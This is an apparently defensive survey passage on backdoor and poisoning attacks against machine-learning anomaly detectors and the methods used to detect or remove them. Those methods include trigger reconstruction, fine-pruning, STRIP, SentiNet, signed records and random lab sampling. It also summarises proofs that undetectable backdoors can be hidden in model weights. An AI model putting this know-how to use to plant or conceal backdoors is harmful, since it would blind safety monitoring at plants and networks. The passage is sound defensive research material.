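A more obvious idea is to run an outlier detector on the training data. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tried this in *CatBack* on tables that mix numbers with categories such as occupation. Their attack turns the categories into numbers, calculates one alteration that can be added to any row, and labels the altered rows as the attacker's target class. This is a dirty-label attack on classifiers, so the results apply only indirectly to detectors trained on normal data.

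Two outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and DBSCAN, were tested with 2% of the rows poisoned. Isolation Forest flags rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and DBSCAN flags rows in sparse regions.

| Data | Method | Poisoned rows flagged | Clean rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Census income | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
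| Forest cover | Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| Forest cover | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

Isolation Forest did worse than picking 520 census rows at random, which would have caught about ten poisoned ones. This is probably because the attack penalises distance from the most common value in each column, so the poisoned rows look more typical than many genuine ones. Isolation Forest would have the same problem with clean-label poison built from very ordinary normal data.

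The spectral signatures method failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the researchers supplied the number of poisoned rows and chose settings they thought favoured the defender. It mostly worked on a small table of bank customers. Methods that examine or repair the trained model did little better. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, which look for signs of a backdoor in a model, found none, and more than 75% of attempts to remove one by fine-pruning (cutting out neurons and retraining briefly) failed.

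Tajalli and colleagues also retrained models after shifting a quarter of the columns in some of the data, to imitate changing conditions. The attack's success rate fell to 19% and 24% for one type of model but stayed at 99% and 92% for another. They suggest scheduled retraining as a possible defence, but an operator could not rely on it.

The researchers calculated the alteration on a clean model, so some of the attack's success may be evasion, as with the BATOD triggers.

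### Signed records

Statistical screening is used to look for signs of tampering in the data, whereas signed records can prove that some kinds of tampering took place. Dahme proposes a system of signed records for the vehicle-sound classifier described earlier.

The system computes a hash, or checksum, of each record's identifier, label, sound file and the features calculated from that file. It then hashes these in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, represents the whole dataset. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The data's owner signs the root and can publish it in a log that nobody can rewrite.

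Before training, the trainer recalculates the root of the hash tree and stops if it differs from the signed one. Relabelling a single truck as a car changes that record's hash and every hash above it, up to the root. An auditor can check one record in a dataset of 9,600 against the root using about 14 hashes, without needing the whole dataset.

Dahme lists signed records as a control that detects both false labels and backdoors, but signatures reveal only changes made after signing. The system would still sign readings from a sensor placed in a bottle of clean water, false vibrations from a loudspeaker or a false status flag. An insider who edits the records before signing, or who holds the signing key, can also give poisoned data a valid signature.

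If the instrument signed each reading as soon as it took it, attackers would have less time to tamper with the data than if the operator signed the finished dataset. Investigators who later suspected a backdoor would also have an original to compare with. When an outside company trains the detector, the signatures prove which records the operator sent, but someone the operator trusts must watch or repeat the training to confirm that the company used those records and nothing else.

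## Inspecting and repairing the trained model

A customer who receives only a finished model has no training data to screen but can still examine the model. The best-developed method is to try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour by comparing classes with one another. This is a problem for anomaly detectors because an attacker usually has only the "normal" verdict to target.

### Reconstructing a trigger

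A small mark is enough to move any image into the attacker's target class in a backdoored classifier, while moving every image into one class in a clean classifier usually takes a large change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test for backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest mark that moves all images into that class.

A mark has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a new colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it completely). The marked image is

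A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For a class y, the search uses clean images x and minimises

ℓ(y, f(A(x))) + λ|m|.

Here f is the model, ℓ measures how far its prediction is from y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The search adjusts the weight λ so that the mark still changes the model's prediction to y for more than 99% of the images.

The defender then looks for a class with an unusually small mask. Suppose a model has five classes with masks of 12, 60, 64, 66 and 70 pixels. The median is 64, and the masks differ from it by 52, 4, 0, 2 and 6 pixels. The median of these differences is 4, which is multiplied by 1.4826, a standard correction, to get a unit of 5.9 pixels. The test flags any mask more than two units below the median, so it flags the 12-pixel mask, which is 8.8 units below.

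The test flagged all six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tried and none of the clean versions. It identified the correct target class each time, but in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes it also wrongly flagged 23 others. The reconstructed mark can differ from the attacker's trigger. In the digit model it was in the correct corner but slightly too small, and in one face-recognition model it was less than a tenth of the trigger's size and in a different place.

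### Why two verdicts are too few

An anomaly detector has only two output classes, "normal" and "anomalous". If their masks differ in size, the median is halfway between the two sizes, so both masks are the same distance from it. That distance is also the median absolute deviation, so dividing it by the deviation scaled by 1.4826 always gives 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. The test can therefore never flag either mask, however small it is.

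Comparing the two masks would work poorly in any case, because almost any strange change makes a normal input look anomalous, while it is hard to make every anomaly look normal.

Classifiers with several normal classes provide more masks to compare, but the method assumes that most classes are uninfected. BATOD labels its poisoned samples as known classes and might infect many of those classes. Seven repair methods failed to neutralise its triggers.

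*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) describes a method that tests each class on its own. For each image, the defender searches for the smallest change that flips the model's classification, then applies that change to other images of the same class. A change calculated for one image seldom works on another in a clean classifier, but in a backdoored one the search tends to find something like the trigger, which works on nearly all of them. The defender suspects a backdoor if a change flips the classification of more than half of the other images on average.

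The cut-off of one half comes from a short calculation. Take two random images from the class. Let p be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and q the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one of the two changes works, and it is equally likely to be either. The average share is therefore

p + (1 − p − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2,

which exceeds one half only if p is greater than q.

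With 20 clean images per class, the test succeeded on 239 of 250 backdoored two-class image classifiers. The version that searches for faint patterns raised no false alarms on 145 clean classifiers, and the version that searches for patches raised 14.

To use this test on an anomaly detector, the defender would need about 20 real anomalies. The cut-off might also be wrong for anomalies that differ mainly in degree. In the clean toy water monitor, subtracting 0.8 from the reading lets polluted water at 2.5 pass, and subtracting 1.3 lets water at 3.0 pass. Subtracting 1.3 also hides the water at 2.5, but subtracting 0.8 doesn't hide the water at 3.0. For any two different polluted levels up to 1.4 apart, the larger subtraction likewise hides both and the smaller hides only one, so the average share is exactly one half without any backdoor. If the search subtracted slightly more than necessary,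 the average would rise above the cut-off.

### One change that hides every anomaly

A more direct adaptation is to take k known anomalies, a₁ to aₖ, and search for one small change that brings all their scores below the threshold t. The search could minimise

(1/k) × [max{s(A(a₁)) − t, 0} + … + max{s(A(aₖ)) − t, 0}] + λ|m|.

The first part reaches zero when every altered anomaly passes, and the second keeps the change small.

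In the toy water monitor, a mask that covers one reading can hide pollution whether or not the model has a backdoor. In the version with dirty-label poisoning, setting the flag to 1 hides polluted water at levels from 2.0 to 4.0. In the clean version, replacing the contaminant level with 1.0 hides all pollution, but that is a forged measurement, which would fool any detector. The defender therefore has to stop the search from changing the readings that show the anomaly. When the search can't change the contaminant level, it finds the flag in the backdoored monitor and nothing in the clean one.

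In the water network, the defender could restrict the search to the 12 pump and valve states. These allow 4,096 combinations, so a program could try every one on all 3,596 attack records, which would require computing about 15 million scores. A combination that sharply reduced recall would be worth investigating.

The defender would still need a baseline, because clean detectors have blind spots too, as Erba and colleagues' evasion tests showed. The obvious baseline is the same search run on detectors trained on trusted data. However, an operator who already has a good detector trained on such data hardly needs the suspect one. The comparison would be most useful to a buyer whose own detector is good enough to serve as a reference but worse than the vendor's.

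The anomalies must also be varied, or the search may find a change that hides only one kind of them. Simulated anomalies, like those in BATADAL, might be enough. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a search on an anomaly detector.

### Searches on models without classes

In *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on models that output numbers, such as the direction of a person's gaze. A backdoored model gives the same output for every image with the trigger. The defender can't try every possible output, so the method searches for a small change to the images that makes their outputs as similar as possible. It also requires the angles between the network's internal features and its output weights to become similar, a pattern the researchers found in all eight combinations of attack and dataset they examined.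 They report that the method did much better than four defences adapted from classifiers, including Neural Cleanse.

An anomaly score is a number too, but a backdoor only has to keep it below the threshold, so the score can still vary. A search on normal data would also be uninformative, because normal inputs already have similar, low scores. The method fits CEA-List's damage detector best, because that model was trained to report a defect radius of zero whenever the trigger is present. The defender would have to apply the search to the radius alone, since the estimated position still varies.

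*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) examines encoders, the networks that supply features to other models. The triggers it reconstructed from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean ones and tended to cluster near the corner where the real trigger was. A developer who builds a distance-based detector on a downloaded encoder could run this check on the encoder first, without needing any examples of anomalies.

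Experience with classifiers suggests that reconstruction is worth pursuing. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. The main alternative is to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights. This is faster, but it works best on small models and with a set of reference models for comparison. The buyer of a detector built for one plant is unlikely to have such a set.

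The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut from its data. A reconstructed trigger therefore proves that the model has a weakness but not that anyone planted it. This may matter little to an operator, since an attacker could exploit either kind of weakness.

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. The defender runs clean data through the network and removes the least active neurons, because neurons that are idle on ordinary inputs may serve only the backdoor. Pruning reduces accuracy, so the defender then trains the network a little more on clean data.

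Walita and colleagues expected pruning to damage their autoencoder, but they did not test this. Each neuron in its input and output layers corresponds to one sensor or actuator, so a defender can prune only the layers in between. Those layers compress the readings step by step and rebuild them, and few of their neurons are likely to be spare.

Results from other models make the concern plausible. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly reduced the performance of their traffic-sign classifier. Du and colleagues point out that a few neurons can decide a classifier's result, because only its highest output needs to be right. They contrast this with models that predict numbers, where every neuron affects the output. An autoencoder is a model of this second kind, and it predicts 43 numbers at once.

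The damage could also hide anomalies. In the earlier worked example, the water-network detector had a threshold of 0.004 and caught an anomaly that scored 0.0058. If pruning raised the scores of many normal records to 0.006, the operator would have to raise the threshold, perhaps to 0.008, to stop the false alarms. The detector would then miss the anomaly even without the trigger if the anomaly's score stayed below the new threshold. Anyone who tests fine-pruning on a detector should therefore measure recall with and without the trigger, after resetting the threshold.

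### Active paths in an intrusion detector

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* proposes a more selective repair. It applies to networks whose neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. For any one record, the neurons at zero drop out, and the rest of the network up to its final output step is a linear formula. The contribution of feature j to the prediction for record i is then

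φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼxᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the feature's value and βᵢⱼ its slope in that formula.

The researchers cluster the records by these contributions and compare each cluster with the largest one. If a single feature accounts for most of the difference, an analyst checks whether its values look suspicious. Activation clustering, by comparison, doesn't show which feature is responsible. To remove the backdoor without retraining, the researchers find the connections that records with the trigger commonly use and set to zero those that lead from the suspect feature into the first hidden layer.

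They tested this on a classifier of network traffic with 121 input features and about 10,500 weights. The trigger was a maximum "time to live" (a counter that limits how far a packet can travel) of 66, while ordinary traffic had values from 62 to 64. They added the trigger to 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones among them as benign. A second trigger also set the minimum time to live to 61.

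In the first experiment, one cluster contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66, and the other contained 38,642, only three of which had that value. The table gives the share of records the model classified correctly before and after the repair.

| Records | Before, no trigger | Before, with trigger | After, no trigger | After, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, first trigger | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
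| Malicious, second trigger | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |
| Benign, first trigger | 99.48% | 99.98% | 99.50% | 98.90% |
| Benign, second trigger | 99.57% | 99.99% | 99.71% | 99.96% |

The repair restored recall on triggered attacks almost completely, with hardly any downside. The test probably included only 231 malicious records, since the figures for them all match whole numbers out of 231, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

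The test was easy in other ways too. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, and the value 66 never occurs in the original data, so listing the training set's values would have revealed it. The method also requires data that contain the trigger, which a customer with only the finished model would lack. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting. The contrast between the clusters was weaker with two trigger features than with one, so a trigger spread over many features might be harder to find.

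The classifier also learned from labelled attacks. An autoencoder has one output for each reading and no output for "benign", so a defender would have to calculate each feature's contribution to the reconstruction error instead. That seems feasible, but the experiment gives no evidence about whether a trigger would stand out.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test can detect. The attacker trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster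 than a fixed power of the problem's size.

They prove this in two settings. In the first, the customer can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker can then backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. An input with a valid signature gets the attacker's answer, and every other input gets the original model's answer. If the signature scheme is secure, the customer can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The guarantee doesn't cover a customer who can read the model's code or weights.

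This result seems to extend to anomaly detectors, since a detector with a threshold is a two-class classifier. The attacker would need room in the input for the signature, though. A large picture has plenty, but a common type of signature is 512 bits long and would take up about 17 bits in each of the water network's 31 sensor readings.

In the second setting, the customer sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers the algorithm starts from. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features (randomly chosen waves) and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. For the first, it assumes that a problem based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve, and for the second, that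 a problem called sparse PCA is. It does not cover deep autoencoders or Deep SVDD.

### Hiding a backdoor among the weights

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the second kind of guarantee to deep image classifiers. Its proof also relies on sparse PCA. In this problem, one must decide whether random points in d dimensions vary equally in every direction or vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only k of the d coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can decide this if k is at most about √d and the extra variation is small enough.

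The attacker takes a trained classifier and edits its last, fully connected layers. Each edited column of weights changes from w to

w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise, s is the hidden sparse direction and ξ is a random number that sets the strength. The term ξs carries the trigger's signal from layer to layer, and η conceals it. The comparison model has the noise but no signal, w + η. Telling the two models apart then amounts to solving sparse PCA.

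The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, that the original classifier favours its predicted class by a clear margin on almost all inputs, and that the noise is too weak to change these predictions. It also applies only in the limit of very wide layers.

The theorem shows that a test can't separate a backdoored model from a clean one with added noise, but not that the noise itself is undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound test must accept the noisy clean model, since it behaves like the original. But a buyer could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, which would exclude few honest suppliers' models if those suppliers don't add noise.

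The attack's average success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6% across nine combinations of network and dataset. Three trigger-reconstruction methods, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from the noisy clean ones, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was a better indicator. One type of network scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10 without the backdoor and 78.3% with it. Results for the clean versions varied by less than a point, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught many of those backdoored models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee for layers of a particular width.

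The attack could probably be adapted to a fault classifier, with "no fault" as the target class. It does not directly apply to an autoencoder or a distance-based detector, which has no target class in its last layer. The proof would need changes too, because the noise would have to preserve anomaly scores, not just the predicted class.

### What poisoning alone can hide

Both of these proofs assume that the attacker has more than access to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this extra access matters. Suppose that information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure then learns to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the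 trigger about as accurately as the backdoored model does. This kind of poisoning therefore can't install a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

The argument does not cover attackers who edit weights, manipulate the random numbers or design poisoned inputs around the trigger. It applies to a fault classifier trained on false labels. A detector trained only on normal data has no such labels, so the theorem in its current form does not apply to it. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which defenders usually lack.

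### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. The simplest approach is to train the model further on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues did this with 1% of the training set. On traffic signs, the attack's success rate against one network fell from 60.8% to 21.9%, but against two networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was still at least 99%. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoors can survive such training intact. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be sure that a repaired model is clean.

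Another approach is to add random noise to an input several times and combine the model's answers. This helps if the backdoor affects only a tiny region around the altered input. It would fail on the poisoned toy monitor, where flagged readings slightly above or below 3.0 pass too.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead query the model far from the suspect input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers, with wraparound at some maximum, but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. Since each query looks random, a wrong answer planted at x + y has little influence. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most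 common result.

The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. For a linear function f, for example, f(x) = f(r) + f(x − r) for any r, so the defender can calculate f(x) without querying the model on x. The researchers prove versions of this for answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and for yes-or-no answers close to rules such as shallow decision trees. They make no assumptions about how the attacker built the model. The defender only needs to query the model, but it must be accurate on most ordinary inputs.

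These conditions suit anomaly detection poorly. A squared distance from a fixed centre is a polynomial in the readings, but a deep network's anomaly score generally is not. The accuracy condition is a bigger obstacle. Nearly all ordinary inputs are normal, so a detector could be wrong about every anomaly and still meet the condition. The defender would also have to infer an anomaly's score from queries that mostly resemble normal data. The proofs show that a backdoor can in principle be removed without first being detected, but they don't yet provide a method for the detectors described here.

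The operator can also discard the suspect model and train a new one. Wang and colleagues note that this is difficult for customers who lack the expertise or the original data. It is easier for a small detector, such as one with 10,500 weights, but the operator still needs records that nobody has tampered with, because retraining on the poisoned records would bring the backdoor back.

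## Checking inputs while the detector is running

A backdoor works only if the trigger is in the input, so an operator who checks each input as it arrives doesn't have to guess the trigger, as someone examining the finished model must. Most of these checks come from research on classifiers. They alter the input and measure how the model's answer changes. A plant's detector usually takes time series as input, and *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on backdoors in forecasting models, notes that the use of such checks on time series remains largely unexplored.

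### Mixing each input with others

In a typical backdoored image classifier, the trigger determines the predicted class regardless of the rest of the image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect triggered images. It blends each incoming image with up to 100 random clean ones and runs the blends through the model. Blending an image of an 8 with one of a 3 usually produces an uncertain prediction. If the 8 carries the trigger, the model still predicts the attacker's class with near certainty.

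They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities y₁ to y_M,

H = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + … + y_M log₂ y_M),

averaged over the blends. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 3.32, when all ten are equally likely. The defender measures it on clean images and sets a cut-off that, say, 1% of them fall below. Any incoming image below the cut-off is suspect.

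With that cut-off, the method caught every triggered image in the tests on CIFAR-10 and street signs, but missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger. Ten blends were enough for street signs, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020) allowed 3% false alarms and found that STRIP missed between 5.8% and 100% of triggered images, depending on the trigger. It missed nearly all triggered images when the trigger was a square that moved around, a colour filter over the whole picture, or a mark that made the model read each digit as the next one up. With that last trigger, the attacker's intended output depends on the digit, so blending the image with another can change it.

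An attacker can also train the model to be unsure about blends that contain the trigger. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. But the entropy of clean images rose from an average of 1.1 to always above 3, which a defender could notice without having seen the trigger.

STRIP does not work directly on anomaly detectors, because normal inputs also keep their verdict when averaged together. In the toy water monitor, the average of two clean-water readings is another clean-water reading, so it passes. Averaging can instead change the verdict on a triggered anomaly. With dirty-label poisoning, averaging the triggered anomaly (3.0, 1) with the clean reading (1.0, 0) gives (2.0, 0.5), which scores 0.71 and raises the alarm because a flag value of 0.5 is too low to activate the backdoor.

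### Moving the suspect part

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) finds the region of an image that most influenced the model's answer and pastes it onto 100 clean test images. If many of these get the same answer as the suspect image, the region may be a trigger. A large region can also change the answer by covering the object, so *SentiNet* also pastes random noise of the same shape in the same place and records the model's confidence. A trigger changes many answers, while noise in its place leaves the model confident.

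On a backdoored face-recognition model, the method caught 365 of the 368 triggered images that had fooled the model and wrongly flagged 0.3% of clean ones. On Gu and colleagues' street-sign model, it caught 114 of 134 (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs (13.1%). Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to that network's coarse maps of influential regions. Each check took about 2.5 seconds. Large, partly transparent patches could escape detection. The method also caught 98.5% of images with a patch designed to fool an untampered model, so a flagged image doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

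In the corresponding test for an anomaly detector, the defender copies the suspect readings from an input that raised no alarm into a recorded anomaly that the detector catches, then checks whether the alarm stops. Walita and colleagues thought that SentiNet's approach could identify the false pump and valve states in their water network, but they did not test it. They warned that it would complicate the system and might cause false alarms.

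Finding the suspect readings is harder in a detector than in an image classifier. A classifier's answer of "speed limit" depends on something in the picture, but a detector's "normal" verdict depends largely on the absence of anything odd, so no reading stands out as its cause. The operator would probably have to test groups of readings in turn, such as all those that one controller manages. With ten groups and 20 recorded anomalies, the operator would need to compute 200 extra scores per record, which is easy when records arrive every 15 minutes. False alarms are a bigger problem, because at 96 records a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about one a day, and SentiNet's 13.1% rate on street signs would produce 12 or 13.

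### The transplant test on the toy monitor

Suppose the toy monitor's training set contains three clean readings without the flag, three genuine maintenance readings of clean water with the flag, and the attacker's three polluted readings with the flag. The operator also has a recorded anomaly, (3.0, 0), which raises the alarm. The table compares two tests on readings that the monitor has passed. One copies the reading's flag to the recorded anomaly, and the other clears the flag in the reading.

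| Reading that passed | Flag copied to (3.0, 0) | Flag cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water, no flag (1.0, 0) | Alarm continues, accept | No change, accept |
| Clean water, flag (1.0, 1) | Alarm stops, suspect | No alarm, accept |
| Polluted water, flag (3.0, 1) | Alarm stops, suspect | Alarm starts, suspect |

The transplant catches the triggered anomaly, but it also rejects every clean-water reading taken during maintenance, because it tests whether the maintenance flag can hide an anomaly, not whether this reading contains one. If the station takes a reading every four hours and is under maintenance 5% of the time, the test produces about 110 false alarms a year. The first one is still useful because it reveals the backdoor. A monitor trained without the poisoned samples gives (3.0, 1) a score of 1.8, which still raises the alarm, so the test accepts the maintenance reading.

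The test fails if the operator transplants the wrong reading. For example, copying a contaminant level of 1.0 into the recorded anomaly removes the pollution and stops the alarm, so every clean reading would look suspect. A control like SentiNet's noise helps detect this mistake. The operator replaces the same reading with an ordinary value from another record, and if the alarm still stops, the transplant has only overwritten the evidence of the anomaly.

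Clearing the flag works better in this example because it tests the incoming reading itself. The defender has to know which value to restore, which is simple for a flag but not for 12 pump and valve states.

Both tests fail if a high reading can be legitimate when the flag is set. If staff run a test solution at 3.0 through the instrument during maintenance, an unpoisoned monitor will also learn to accept (3.0, 1). Its outputs could then be identical to the poisoned monitor's, and no test based on outputs could distinguish the two.

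Copying a suspected trigger onto a known anomaly would work better for some published attacks than for others. The white corner squares in *BadSAD* are easy to copy onto a picture of a known anomaly. For Cheng and Yuan's log sequences, the operator would keep the 34 trigger entries and put several abnormal entries in the other six positions, because even clean detectors often miss one or two. A generator like Jean and Kuniyilh's alters each record differently, so an alteration copied from one record may have no effect on another.

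### Separating triggers from ordinary drift

A plant or network changes over time, so a run-time check will also receive inputs that are new but harmless. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to distinguish these from triggered inputs in a poisoned intrusion detector, a classifier that labels network traffic as benign or malicious. They poisoned 5% of the benign training samples without changing any labels, and the attack succeeded 77% to 86% of the time. To imitate drift, they left one application, such as Gmail, out of the training data.

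One check replaces an input's most influential features with values from a random malicious sample. It repeats this 100 times at each of several noise levels, from 0 to 200 replaced features, and records how far the model's average "malicious" score moves from its original value. Replacing enough features should destroy the trigger, and the model should then detect the attack.

With 100 features replaced, the score changed by about 225% for triggered samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar benign and malicious traffic. This is the opposite of STRIP, where triggered inputs change the least. STRIP's blending tends to leave a bold trigger visible while obscuring the rest of the image, but replacing the most influential features is likely to alter the trigger. A defender who doesn't know how a trigger will respond can't tell in advance whether a large or a small change is suspicious.

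The method might also flag many harmless Gmail sessions as triggered samples, because the best cut-off was between 140% and 160%, about where the average Gmail sample lies. When the researchers left out Tinba, a family of malicious software, its samples changed no more than familiar traffic did. The researchers suggest that this is because Tinba traffic overlaps with other classes. Another possible reason is that Tinba is already malicious, so values from other malicious samples would make little difference.

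Drift severely affected DUBIOUS, an earlier noise test. DUBIOUS caught 96% of triggered samples, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly from flagging benign traffic, and the error rate rose to 72% when the researchers applied it to Gmail. Yudin and colleagues' own test uses malicious samples as a source of noise, so it suits a detector with labelled attacks. A detector trained only on normal data would need another source of noise.

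Several run-time checks are themselves anomaly detectors. SentiNet learns from clean images which test results are normal. *STEP* (2026), a method for audio, trains detectors on how clean recordings respond to alterations and flags recordings that respond differently. These checks need examples that the attacker hasn't touched, or they may learn to treat the trigger's effect as normal.

### Rebuilding the picture from its features

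If an attacker has backdoored the encoder that supplies a detector's features, the features of a picture containing the trigger don't match what the picture shows. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) checks for this mismatch by adapting a pretrained image generator to rebuild pictures from the suspect encoder's features. If the trigger gives a picture of a dog the features of a banana, the rebuilt picture will probably show a banana or something meaningless. A second, trusted encoder then measures how similar the original and rebuilt pictures are.

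The features don't contain every detail of the image, so the generator can't restore them all. The method therefore compares what the pictures show rather than their individual pixels. Across three attacks, it distinguished triggered images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.997, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 for a pixel comparison.

Against seven attacks, DEFUSE caught 75.5% to 98.0% of triggered images, and 77% to 92% of the images it flagged were triggered. The share of flagged images that were triggered would be much lower where triggers are rare. On chest X-rays, the method caught 87% of triggered images but also flagged 17% of clean ones. It did better on skin lesions, catching 97% of triggered images and flagging 8% of clean ones.

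In another test, an attacker who knew the whole method added faint noise to make the two pictures look more alike. This lowered the AUC to 0.78, but adding random noise to the attacked images raised it to 0.90.

They did not test DEFUSE on an anomaly detector built on such an encoder, and there is reason to doubt it would work well there. An attacker hiding a cracked part would give the picture the features of an intact part rather than those of an unrelated object such as a banana. The generator would then rebuild an intact part, and a comparison that overlooks small differences would rate the two pictures as similar. By default, DEFUSE flags a picture only if the similarity is below 0.1, where identical pictures score 1. The method might catch a trigger that makes a foreign object pass as normal, but probably not one that hides a small defect.

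### A second detector

All these checks run inputs through the suspect model. A second detector trained on separately sourced data can check inputs without using that model, and a trigger it never learned should have no special effect on it. In the toy example, a monitor trained only on the three original readings detects the triggered anomaly, but it also flags clean water during maintenance.

If the operator responds to an alarm from either detector, two detectors that each flag 0.5% of normal records will together raise false alarms on up to 1%. The second detector also misses whatever a clean detector would miss, which averaged 42% of attack records in the water network.

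Fu and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence, although they tested image classifiers. They kept the suspect network's feature extractor but used clean data to train a replacement for its decision-making part. They treated an input as suspect if the original and the replacement gave different decisions. A separate check, also trained on clean data, looked for unusual features. Together, the two checks reduced the attack success rate to below 10% in 10 of 11 backdoored networks. In the eleventh, where the trigger was a colour filter, the rate was still 69.6%, but it fell to 7.75% after they added noise to the clean training data.

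In two of the experiment's networks, the replacement's decision matched the backdoored one on 94% of triggered images, even though the replacement was trained on clean data. The shared features had apparently already made those images look like the attacker's class. The check for unusual features caught nearly all of these images, but it missed almost all triggered images in several other networks. The protection also reduced accuracy on clean face images from about 98% to 88%. Halving the clean data raised the attack success rate in one network from 0.1% to 37.6%.

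An attacker can defeat two detectors at once if they share a pretrained encoder, an outside trainer or a set of poisoned records. When Kravchik and colleagues ran two detectors on the same poisoned data, the attacker needed more poisoned data but still succeeded. Two detectors that retrain on the same incoming data can also be gradually poisoned together. Even if they are trained separately, both will accept false readings that look entirely normal if they rely on the same sensor.

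### Fixed physical and legal limits

A fixed limit, such as a legal maximum for a contaminant, is not learned from data, so nobody can poison it through a training set. This reasoning does not apply to a threshold calculated from recorded data, such as the mean error plus five standard deviations.

Physical limits can catch some anomalies that don't exceed any allowed maximum. If 50 cubic metres of water flow into a tank every hour, 30 flow out, and the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, the level must rise by 20/100 = 0.2 metres an hour. A level sensor that reports no change for five hours is therefore wrong by a metre, even if the anomaly detector raises no alarm. A similar rule could expose the false pump states in the water network.

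Limits miss anomalies that stay within them, and catching those is the main reason to use a learned detector. Limits also depend on the same readings as the detector, so a sampling tube placed in a bottle of clean water gets past both a legal limit and the detector. If an attacker falsifies only the tank level, it will no longer match the measured flows, but an attacker who controls the level sensor and both flow meters can make all three agree. If one controller reports all three readings, the attacker only has to break into that controller.

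A status flag is another shared weakness. If the rule ignores readings marked as maintenance, a false maintenance mark that triggers the backdoor also disables the limit.

### Laboratory samples at random times

A laboratory sample measures the water itself, so it works even if the attacker controls both the detector and its sensors, provided that someone else takes the sample and the plant doesn't know when. It can also help locate the fault. If the laboratory and the monitor's raw data both show 3.0 but there was no alarm, something is wrong with the detector or its alarm. If the laboratory finds 3.0 but the raw data show 1.0, someone may have deceived the sensor.

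The chance of catching pollution depends on how long it lasts. If the water is polluted for a share f of the year and inspectors take m samples at independent random times, the chance that at least one falls in a polluted period follows the same formula as spot checks of labels:

1 − (1 − f)^m.

| Polluted time in a year | Chance with 12 samples | Chance with 52 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 18 days) | 46% | 93% |
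| 1% (about 4 days) | 11% | 41% |
| One episode of 6 hours | 0.8% | 3.5% |

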